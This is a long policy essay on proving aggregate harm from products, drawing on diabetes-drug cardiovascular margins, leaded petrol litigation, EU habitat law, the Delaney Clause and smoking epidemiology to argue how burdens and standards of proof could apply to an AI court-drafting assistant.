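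In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis combining the results of many trials of rosiglitazone, a drug sold in the United States since 1999. They estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Many researchers criticized their methods. In *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, Turner (2020), one of these critics, recalls testifying that the analysis was too poorly done to deserve any weight. The FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market, and the agency did so.

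In 2010, the FDA restricted the drug after its advisers split 20 to 12 against withdrawal. It lifted the restrictions on prescribing in 2013, after a re-examination of the maker's large trial had substantially reduced its concern. Turner, who had taken the drug's side from the start, concludes that the 2007 analysis did not reflect its true effect on heart attacks, and the FDA's later decisions support him. Patients and doctors still spent six years in doubt about a drug that had already been on sale for eight, because nobody had recorded enough heart attacks before approval to settle the question.

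### 1.8 before approval, 1.3 after

The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance that was formally only a recommendation. Under that guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), makers had to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug with those in a control group. An independent committee that did not know who had taken the drug would decide which events counted. The makers would then calculate the relative risk, the rate of these events among patients on the drug divided by the rate in the control group, and look at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

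If the upper end was 1.8 or more, the maker had to run a large safety trial before applying for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve a drug whose benefits justified the risk, but the maker generally had to run a further trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the maker usually didn't need to run a trial after approval.

Chong and colleagues illustrated the 1.3 margin with hypothetical trials with 611 events each. In one, 316 events occur on the drug and 295 in the comparison group. The estimated relative risk is 1.07, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.25, so the drug passes. In another, the split is 326 to 285 and the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.33, so the drug fails. Neither increase is statistically significant, so a maker could have reported "no evidence of harm" in both cases.

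A drug can also meet the margin and still cause heart attacks. A big enough trial might put the relative risk between 1.05 and 1.15, which would show harm and still satisfy the 1.3 rule. The FDA guarded against a version of this at the earlier stage by warning that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. The lower end would then be about 1.25, so the interval would exclude a relative risk of 1, which would mean no added risk.

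The guidance contains no derivation of 1.8 or 1.3. European regulators adopted similar requirements in 2012 but set no margins in advance (*Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk*, 2015). That leaves room for judgment about an unusual drug, but the company and the regulator may end up arguing about what is tolerable when both already know the result. Setting a margin in advance is supposed to prevent this.

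### What the trials found and what they cost

Makers ran much larger trials than before. At the time of approval, the FDA had data on 40 relevant events for saxagliptin and 38 for liraglutide. The later trials recorded 1,222 and 1,302. The additional events mattered for saxagliptin because, in one analysis of the early trials, the drug had appeared to roughly halve the risk. In the large trial, the relative risk was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12.

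By October 2018, the FDA had reviewed nine completed trials or trial programmes, and every drug had met the 1.3 margin. The highest upper end of any confidence interval was 1.17. Some drugs also protected the heart. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial* describes a plan to test empagliflozin against the 1.3 margin first and then look for a benefit. Cardiovascular deaths were 38% lower on the drug, and in December 2016 the FDA approved it for preventing them in patients who also had heart disease.

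The trials also found harms that the rule did not target. Patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often than patients on placebo (289 against 228). Eye damage was more common on semaglutide, and amputations emerged as a concern with canagliflozin. The main trials before approval had missed all of these harms. Passing the test for heart attacks and strokes did not show that a drug was safe in other ways, and meeting its margin for delay would not show that a court assistant was either.

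*New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* reports that more than 160,000 people have enrolled in these trials since 2008. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the planners of the sitagliptin trial expected to need about 14,000 patients and six years to see about 611 events. AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) reported that many people credited the trials with changing diabetes care, but the trials' cost had become a reason to change them.

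The FDA's advisers also split, voting 10 to 9 in October 2018 to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most advisers wanted to replace the two-step margins, and many favoured a single margin before approval, such as 1.5. Some worried that results from patients at high risk of heart attacks would not apply to other patients.

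In March 2020, the agency withdrew the rule. None of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes. The draft that replaced it, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), instead sets a minimum exposure of 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two. It also sets minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. Makers no longer have to "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk" (FDA statement quoted in Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*), though the FDA can still ask for this when a particular drug raises concern.

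Ten years of good results were a fair reason to spend less on the same question. But the new minimums ensure only that someone looks for harm, and don't define a result that would count as failure. A maker could meet them all with data that don't rule out a sizeable increase in heart attacks.

### How many events a margin requires

The price of a margin can be worked out before a trial starts. Assume two groups of equal size and a drug with no true effect. If the trial records D events in total, about half fall in each group, and the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk, a measure of how far chance moves the estimate, is roughly

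√(2/D + 2/D) = 2/√D

The upper end of the 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. Chance will also push the estimate itself up in some trials, and in one trial out of ten it will land more than 1.28 standard errors too high. For a harmless drug to pass nine times out of ten, which statisticians call 90% power, the logarithm of the margin M therefore has to cover both distances:

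ln M = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D, so D ≈ 42/(ln M)²

For a margin of 1.8, ln M is 0.588, its square is 0.345, and the trial needs 122 events. The FDA officials' figures for the wider margins in the table below match the formula, and the last row applies the formula to a further margin.

| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years if 3% have an event each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 |
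| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 |
| 1.02 | about 107,000 | about 3.6 million |

For small margins, halving the permitted increase roughly quadruples the number of events a trial needs. The figures also assume that the product is harmless. If a drug raised the rate by 5%, a trial would need about 920 events instead of 611 to have the same chance of meeting the 1.3 margin.

### When the effect is too small for a trial

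Among a million patients of whom 3% have an event each year, a 2% increase in events means 600 more annually. To rule out that increase, a trial that followed each patient for three years would need about 1.2 million patients, more than seven times as many as all those diabetes trials enrolled combined. A product with hundreds of millions of users can therefore do a great deal of harm through an effect too small for any feasible trial to rule out.

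The same calculation applies to courts. In the Los Angeles audit described earlier, 4% of default judgments had major defects. To show that an AI tool raised that rate by less than 30%, auditors would have to read about 15,000 judgments, half of them from courts without the tool. To rule out an increase of 2% or more, they would have to read 2.7 million. These numbers are too low, because the formula treats events as independent, and cases in one court share the same judges and queue.

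One solution is to measure the contribution instead of the harm. Establishing that an assistant adds 50 filings a month doesn't require an experiment, and the extra wait can be calculated from the court's capacity. This favours a shared limit over a margin. The calculation depends on knowing how the court responds to pressure, and it would be wrong if judges unexpectedly worked faster or shortened hearings.

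Researchers can also look where harm is most likely, as the FDA did when it asked drug makers to include high-risk patients. A study of the most overloaded courts would detect a longer wait sooner than a study of average ones. Another option is to measure an indicator that responds earlier than the harm itself, but such an indicator may not be reliable for every harm. HbA1c, for example, was a good guide to eye damage but a poor one to heart attacks.

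A recovery claim has the same problem, because monitors need roughly as many events as a trial to notice a 2% increase. Court records might supply those events cheaply, but a small difference between the people who use a product and those who don't could easily produce a false 2% increase. If none of these approaches works, the author should report the smallest increase that the data exclude. "We can rule out a rise of more than 30%" is a weak claim about a court, but readers can see from it how large an undetected increase could be.

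### Capability tiers in the European code

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use it to comply with the AI Act. Each provider decides what level of risk it will accept and justifies the choice. For each systemic risk, it must express that choice in measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk.

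A provider may use other criteria in place of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of four that the code specifies: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The code also requires a "safety margin", which allows for errors such as tests missing some of a model's capabilities, but is not a level of harm that the public has agreed to accept.

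Capability tiers make sense for weapons because a model that cannot help anyone build one still cannot when more people use it, and evaluators can test for the ability before release. Aggregate harm, however, depends on the effect of each use, the number of uses and how much the institution can absorb. If four times as many people start using the court assistant, it may add 200 filings a month instead of 50, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A more capable version might even shorten the queue by telling people when their claims are hopeless.

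The mismatch matters most for harmful manipulation, which the European Commission's code describes partly in terms of large populations and damage to democratic processes. A mildly persuasive model that a hundred million people consult every day could shift more votes than a very persuasive one with few users. Elsewhere, the code lists reach among the characteristics of systemic risks and the number of users among their sources, and it requires monitoring after release. A provider may add reach to its tiers for manipulation, but it does not have to.

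Erosion of the courts is not one of the four specified risks, so a provider could in principle set a margin or a shared limit for it. But it might not count as a systemic risk at all, because the code requires such a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and ordinary models can draft a competent small claim. The chairs who led the drafting also urged the Commission to state clearly that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

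A report by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, argues that evaluating systemic risks has to go beyond capability assessments, and proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This would help with a model that can do something dangerous but reliably refuses, and would help less with an aggregate harm such as a longer queue at a court. A simpler addition would be a trigger based on use. For instance, a provider could be required to produce new evidence about manipulation each time its number of users doubled, even if the model had not changed.

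Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Office is enforcing criteria that providers partly define themselves, and that providers need not disclose choices such as what counts as "safe" or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. For aggregate harms, the choice most worth disclosing is the number at which the provider would admit its claim had failed, and the date it chose that number.

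## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

Even with a margin fixed in advance, many studies will not show whether the harm is above or below it. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

Suppose auditors compare courts whose users have the drafting assistant with an equal group of courts whose users don't. They read about 3,000 judgments and find about 122 with major defects. If the assistant raises the defect rate by 30%, the formula from the diabetes trials gives the auditors only about a 30% chance of showing that it raises the rate at all, at the usual 95% level. If the assistant is harmless, they have the same 30% chance of ruling out a 30% increase. Either way, about two audits in three will prove neither harm nor safety. After an inconclusive audit, the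 assistant stays on the market if its critics have the burden of proof and is withdrawn if the developer has it. With 611 defective judgments, fewer than one audit in ten would be inconclusive. The burden of proof therefore matters most when evidence is slow and noisy, as it usually is for aggregate harm.

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, but they don't settle how strong that proof must be. If the standard is low enough, the developer has to prove almost nothing.

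### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports that 13 to 15 workers at the plants making the additive died and more than 300 became psychotic. In May 1925, the makers suspended sales and the US Surgeon General called a conference of industrialists, doctors and trade unionists.

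Everyone there agreed that the deaths in the factories had to stop, but they disagreed about the public, who would breathe small amounts of lead from exhausts for decades. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed that "an actual hazard" existed. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. A doctor from a New York hospital proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that the company would withhold the petrol until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

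Kehoe's rule prevailed. Most of the data before the conference came from the industry or from studies it had sponsored. In January 1926, an expert committee found "at present no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use might in time cause chronic disease and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for it, and sales resumed in June. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) estimates that American engines burned more than 6 million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985.

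Ethyl risked very little by making the promise, because it would keep its market unless lead was proved harmful, and that proof would take decades to arrive. Kehoe also never said how strong the proof had to be. J. F. Cole, who defended leaded petrol in 1975, wrote that people who wanted the industry to prove it safe had not defined "proof", and that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is harmless. His criticism was fair, and it applied equally to the industry's own demand for proof of harm.

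Kehoe had evidence as well as a rule, but the evidence lacked an unexposed baseline. He concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body because he had found it in the blood of factory workers who never handled the additive and in villagers in rural Mexico. But the workers were still exposed to lead in the factory, and the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution while measuring the age of the earth, because lead kept contaminating his samples. He worked in a laboratory with filtered air and tested ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice. In 1965, according to a later Caltech summary, he published an estimate that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, often just below the level of acute poisoning. He estimated that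 lead in city air was about 2,000 times its natural concentration. Patterson said the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical.

Nriagu and Needleman both write as Patterson's admirers, and later research confirmed most of what he predicted. At the time, though, he had shown only that people's exposure to lead was unnatural, not that it made them ill. He suspected that it did, in ways too slight for a doctor to diagnose. However good his measurements were, they could not satisfy a rule that recognised only clinical lead poisoning.

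### The same burden with a lower standard

Before the science on lead was complete, the Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973, the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages over five years. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency had to prove that leaded petrol alone caused actual harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the limits aside. According to Fishbein's *Setting Environmental Standards* (1975), it did so because the EPA had not definitely proved that lead had made a substantial part of the population ill.

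The full D.C. Circuit restored the limits by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), and the majority opinion explains why definite proof was unavailable. People had lived with the current level of emissions for only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Lead was in everyone's air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. It also reached people through food, paint and dust, and nobody could ethically poison volunteers to speed up the research. Anyone trying to study the effect of AI on courts would face similar obstacles, apart from the last.

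The judges left the burden with the agency but lowered the standard. The EPA had to show a "significant risk of harm", but the court did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The agency could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and relationships that researchers suspected but had not confirmed, provided it could justify them rationally and did not rely on hunches. The harm did not have to be more likely than not, because the public could be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser one.

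The majority also rejected the demand to judge petrol separately from other sources of lead. Suppose the air contributes 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood, and food contributes another 30. Neither amount is dangerous by itself, but symptoms can appear at 50 to 60. If regulators had to show that each source was harmful in isolation, they could hardly ever act. They would face the same problem with several AI assistants that each added a few dozen cases to a court's workload.

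Needleman reports that average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 two decades later. He credits the removal of lead from petrol, though restrictions on lead paint must have helped. The EPA had started cutting lead in petrol without the proof that Kehoe had demanded.

### Cockles in the Wadden Sea

The European Union's Habitats Directive moves the burden of proof to the other side and sets a high standard. The leading case concerned the Wadden Sea, a protected area on the Dutch coast where a fishermen's cooperative dredged for cockles by machine. Two conservation groups challenged its licences for 1999 and 2000, arguing that the machines permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm.

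Under Kehoe's rule, that would have settled the matter in favour of the fishermen. The European Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called the Waddenzee judgment, instead interpreted the directive to mean that a national authority may approve a project only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that the site will escape harm. The title of Van Eeckhoutte (2024), *In dubio pro natura* ("when in doubt, for nature"), sums up the principle. The court left the Dutch judges to apply this test to the cockle licences.

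Three features of the judgment are useful for a safety case. It sets a low standard for starting an inquiry, since an authority must order an assessment whenever it cannot exclude a significant effect, and a high standard for approval. The assessment must include the combined effect of other projects. Finally, a long history does not exempt an activity from assessment. The Dutch government argued that the fishing had gone on for years without growing more intense, but the court treated each annual licence as a new project. On the same principle, the developer of the court assistant could not rely on an earlier version having been on sale for three years.

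But the standard would ban almost everything if it were applied literally to a court. Even an audit of 2.7 million judgments, the number needed to rule out a 2% rise in major defects, would leave reasonable doubt about whether the rise was zero. The directive avoids some of this difficulty because the authority judges a project against the objectives set for the site, and the court held that an effect unlikely to undermine those objectives is not significant. The equivalent for a court would be to require strong evidence that the assistant's effect stays within an agreed margin, since no study can supply strong evidence that it has no effect at all.

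The directive also lets a government approve a project despite a negative assessment if there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", there is no alternative, and the government compensates for the damage. The government then has to admit the harm and defend its choice, which is more honest than stretching the evidence to conclude that there is no harm.

### A ban at any dose

The Delaney Clauses in American food and drug law made the size of the risk irrelevant. One of them, from 1960, prohibits any colour additive that the FDA finds to cause cancer in people or animals. Arthur Flemming, then health secretary, told Congress that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. He also argued that because people already couldn't avoid some carcinogens, it was even more important not to add others on purpose.

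By the 1980s, scientists could estimate the risks. A government panel put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, and one in nine million for another, Red No. 19. For comparison, a person who ate one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days would run a risk of one in a million. The FDA approved both dyes as effectively riskless, and the campaign group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for them.

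In January 2025, the FDA (2025) applied the clause when it withdrew permission to use the dye Red No. 3 in food and drugs taken by mouth, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, although by a mechanism that does not occur in humans. The agency said in the same announcement that the available information did not support claims of a risk to people (Covington, *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization*, 2025).

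A rule like this is easy to apply, and a company cannot weaken it by disputing the size of a risk year after year. Flemming's position was also reasonable when nobody could estimate a safe dose, and he expected to ask Congress for more discretion once someone could. But the rule can make people less safe. The judges in the dye case pointed out that a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogen with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. A similar clause for courts might ban any assistant that had ever fabricated a citation, and its users might go back to drafting claims alone or copying them from the internet, whether or not those drafts contained fewer errors.

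### Injury claims and the doubling of risk

People who say that a product injured them usually have to show in an American civil court that it more likely than not did so. When the evidence is a statistical association, some courts have looked for a relative risk above 2. If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 20 in 1,000 exposed people do, the exposure accounts for half of the cases among the exposed. Anything above a doubling makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused a given person's illness, at least if nothing else distinguishes the cases. In general, the share is

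(relative risk − 1) / relative risk

and this is more than one half only when the relative risk is more than 2.

In the saxagliptin trial, 289 patients on the drug were hospitalised for heart failure, against 228 in the comparison group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the relative risk was about 1.27, and the drug accounted for about 61 of the 289 cases, or 21%. Under the doubling rule, all 289 patients would lose, because each case more likely had another cause. The drug maker would pay nothing for 61 hospitalisations that its product probably caused. With enough users, a product with a relative risk of 1.05 could injure thousands of people without giving any of them a winning claim.

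The trials over addictive social media show how plaintiffs can do better when they can point to an identifiable person who was harmed. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube, a day after a New Mexico verdict that campaigners also welcomed, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) describes the suit as a bellwether, a test case for similar claims. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts at $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

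MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury held the companies liable for harming a woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. Her lawyers therefore had to connect a design to an injury in one person, whose life the jury could hear about in detail. They did not have to show how much the platforms had raised the rate of depression among teenagers, and the verdict is not evidence about that rate. A claimant whose case took 18 days longer because of AI-drafted filings would have no comparable injury to describe. Lawsuits may punish some harms from AI, but someone who wants to protect courts from such delays will probably have to persuade a regulator or a legislature instead.

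### Setting the standard from the costs of error

The judges in the EPA case established that a greater harm justifies action on weaker evidence, but they did not say how much weaker. Decision theory gives a simple answer when the only options are to permit a product or restrict it.

Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, P the cost of wrongly permitting it, and R the cost of wrongly restricting it. If the authority permits the product, its expected error cost is p × P. If it restricts the product, the expected error cost is (1 − p) × R, because the restriction is a mistake only when the product is harmless. Restriction is better when

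p × P > (1 − p) × R, which means p > R / (R + P)

If wrongly permitting a product costs nine times as much as wrongly restricting it, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

| Cost of wrongly permitting, if wrongly restricting costs 1 | Restrict when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Under this rule, every standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad one error is relative to the other. Civil courts, which ask whether a claim is "more likely than not" to be true, treat the two errors as equally bad. If Kehoe would have accepted nothing less than 90% certainty that leaded petrol was harmful, he was in effect treating a wrongful ban as nine times as bad as decades of mass lead exposure, a judgment he might have found hard to defend if he had had to state it.

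The probability in the rule is easy to confuse with statistical significance. Suppose the audit of 3,000 judgments estimates that the assistant raised major defects by 20%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 16% to a rise of 71%. The result is not significant. But if nobody had reason beforehand to expect any particular size of effect, the probability that the true increase exceeds a 5% margin is about 77%. An authority that waited for significance would leave the assistant on sale even though that probability is more than seven times the 10% threshold. People with good reason to expect a small effect would reach a lower probability, so both sides should state their expectations before the audit.

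The loss from a mistake also depends on how long the mistake lasts. If the county can detect a growing queue early, withdraw the assistant and pay for extra hearings, the loss from wrongly permitting the assistant might fall from nine units to one, which would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%. Developers can therefore lighten their burden of proof by making the harm easier to reverse, which is a better incentive than rewarding whoever produces the least evidence.

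Adding up these losses still requires a judgment about whose count for more, because the tenants who wait longer for a hearing are not the same people as those who could not have written a claim without help. The public body that ranks the interests at stake should also set and publish the ratio. A rough ratio that people can dispute is more useful than a phrase like "sufficient evidence", which each side will read in its own favour.

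### The case against precaution

Putting the burden of proof on developers means restricting some products that would have done no harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further, arguing that the precautionary principle in its strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it would have treated. People who think that precaution gives clear guidance are usually considering only one of the risks.

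In the county court example, a rule against any measure that might damage access to justice would prohibit the assistant, because it might lengthen the queue. It would also prohibit banning the assistant, because a ban might leave people with good claims unable to file them. The rule can't be applied until someone decides which of the two dangers it covers.

Sunstein's objection is strong against precaution as a general principle, but weaker against the rules that governments have written. The Habitats Directive applies its strict test to listed sites, measures harm against stated objectives, and lets a government override the result for other pressing interests, so it does not tell authorities to avoid all risks. Legislators chose in advance which error they feared more at those sites. The objection shows that they had to choose and should have weighed the consequences of both errors, but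 not that the benefit of the doubt should always go to whoever wants to sell a product.

Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers should anticipate AI's longer-term risks to society, as they already do in public health, climate science and financial markets. Regulators can do this without keeping products off the market until every question is answered. They can make the burden of proof proportionate to the possible harm and raise it in stages, as the FDA did when it accepted a looser margin for diabetes drugs before approval than after it. The EPA likewise ordered a gradual reduction of lead rather than an outright ban.

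For the court assistant, a plausible suspicion of harm could be enough to require a study, and the developer could keep serving a small number of courts in the meantime. To expand beyond those courts, the developer would have to show that the probability of exceeding the margin was below the agreed threshold. The authority would need stronger evidence to ban the assistant permanently, because a permanent ban would also end any chance of learning that the ban was a mistake.

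Staging works only if the early stage can reveal the harm and regulators can refuse the next one. A small trial might add too few cases for any court to notice. After a few years of use, clerks, charities and claimants would also depend on the assistant, so withdrawing it would be harder even if the evidence against it had grown stronger. By the time of the 1976 judgment, for example, ninety per cent of American petrol contained lead, and the EPA needed years to reduce it. The developer should therefore carry the heavier burden of proof before expansion, while it is still easy for regulators to refuse.

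### Who pays for the evidence and who holds it

The 1925 conference on leaded petrol resolved that public funds alone should pay for the investigation into its dangers. The Public Health Service later accepted Kehoe's advice that further studies should continue at the industry's expense. It seemed fair for Ethyl to pay, since it made the profits and taxpayers did not, but the industry also chose the researcher. It built Kehoe's laboratory, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his work, and he boasted of being the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. According to Needleman, industry provided almost all funding for research on lead over the next 50 years.

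Patterson's treatment shows what this meant for a critic. Ethyl representatives visited him and, in his words, tried to "buy me out" with research support. He told them future scientists would show that they were poisoning people. Afterwards, neither the Public Health Service nor the American Petroleum Institute renewed its contract with him, though the surviving account doesn't establish that Ethyl arranged this.

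Developers should pay for evidence about aggregate harm, because they profit from the product and otherwise have little reason to look for it. But they should pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to how much their products are used, and have no part in choosing who does the research. An independent body could commission the studies, fix the indicator and the margin in advance, and require the researchers to publish whatever they found. Exempting small developers would be reasonable until their products, alone or combined with similar ones, reached enough people to matter.

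Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either, because the rules for appointing reviewers matter as much as who pays them. In 1970, the EPA paid the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the evidence on airborne lead. Nobody on the committee had worked on the subject. The council left Patterson out, appointed Kehoe as a consultant and let scientists from DuPont and Ethyl draft parts of the report. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic metre contributed to lead in people's blood.

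Control over data can matter more than who bears the burden of proof or how strong the proof must be, because critics cannot meet that burden with data that only their opponent has seen. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with industrial chemicals, recounts that around 1961 toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, the chemicals once used in many raincoats and food packages, to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

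For the court assistant, the developer knows how many claims people draft, and the court knows what happens to them. Researchers need both sets of records, linked case by case. Neither side should be the only one holding the combined records, because the developer might withhold a bad result and the court might be reluctant to reveal its own mistakes. A national statistics office or a similar public body could hold them, remove names and give qualified researchers access on equal terms. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a way to get some data from large online platforms.

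Developers will object that usage data reveal trade secrets and private conversations. The custodian can mostly answer this objection by collecting counts, dates and case numbers without the text of the drafts. If a developer still refuses to provide the data the study needs, the authority should treat the refusal as a reason to restrict the product. Otherwise, a developer's best strategy would be to withhold its records and then point out that nobody had proved any harm.

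## Judging cause and size when no single case can be traced

Even researchers who can link the developer's records to the court's cannot show that AI-drafted claims slowed any particular case. They have to judge from rates whether the claims are a cause, then estimate how many extra days or wrong judgments they account for.

Epidemiologists had the same problem with lung cancer. In the 1950s, no examination of a tumour could show that cigarettes had caused it. Some non-smokers got the disease, and most smokers never did. *Genetic predisposition to lung cancer* (Law, 1990) gives a lifetime risk of about 15% even for British men who smoke 20 or more cigarettes a day. Yet in 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and matters far more than any other factor.

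### Two studies of smokers

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise, while others suspected car exhausts, tarred roads or tobacco. Smoking hardly stood out as a cause because it was so common. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*).

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who did not have cancer. The patients in each pair were of the same sex and age group and, where possible, from the same hospital. Interviewers asked all of them how much they had smoked over their lives, and counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

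Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer. That figure depends on just 29 non-smokers, so it helps to compare the amounts smoked as well. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others. Comparing amounts is useful when nearly everyone uses a product, because heavy users can still be compared with light ones.

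Interviewers usually knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking about as much as other people without the disease, so the interviewers' beliefs had not noticeably affected the answers. Lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say they inhaled, which did not fit with smoking being a cause of the disease. Doll and Hill reported this result but could not explain it.

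For their second study, Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and then recorded which of them died. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959) summarises the early results from 40,701 doctors. In four and a half years, 84 men aged 35 or over died of lung cancer. The annual death rate from the disease was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. The doctors had described their habits before anyone knew who would fall ill, so a diagnosis could not have changed what they remembered.

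### Could a gene explain it?

Neither study assigned people to smoke, and smokers may differ from other people in ways that affect their risk of lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer. In that case, giving up cigarettes would not protect anyone. Epidemiologists call such a common cause a confounder.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher in 1959 by working out how strong the gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share a of smokers and a share b of non-smokers carry it, researchers will observe a relative risk of

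(1 + a(r − 1)) / (1 + b(r − 1))

When the gene is more common among smokers, the relative risk it produces can never exceed a/b, the ratio of its frequency in smokers to its frequency in non-smokers, however dangerous the gene is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain the whole difference the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carried a gene that raised the risk tenfold, the observed relative risk would be only 5.5/1.9, or about 2.9. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

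Fisher was partly right, since researchers later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking behaviour and lung cancer. But *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) notes that, among people who smoked the same amount, two copies of one such variant raised the odds of lung cancer by a factor of only 1.7. That is far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

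Other evidence also counted against the idea that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. The Surgeon General's committee pointed out in *Cancer*, a chapter of its 1964 report, that lung cancer had increased within a few decades in many countries, much faster than human genes change. Former smokers had lower death rates than people who kept smoking, and the longer ago they had stopped, the lower their rates were. To explain this genetically, one would have to assume that the gene also made some people quit.

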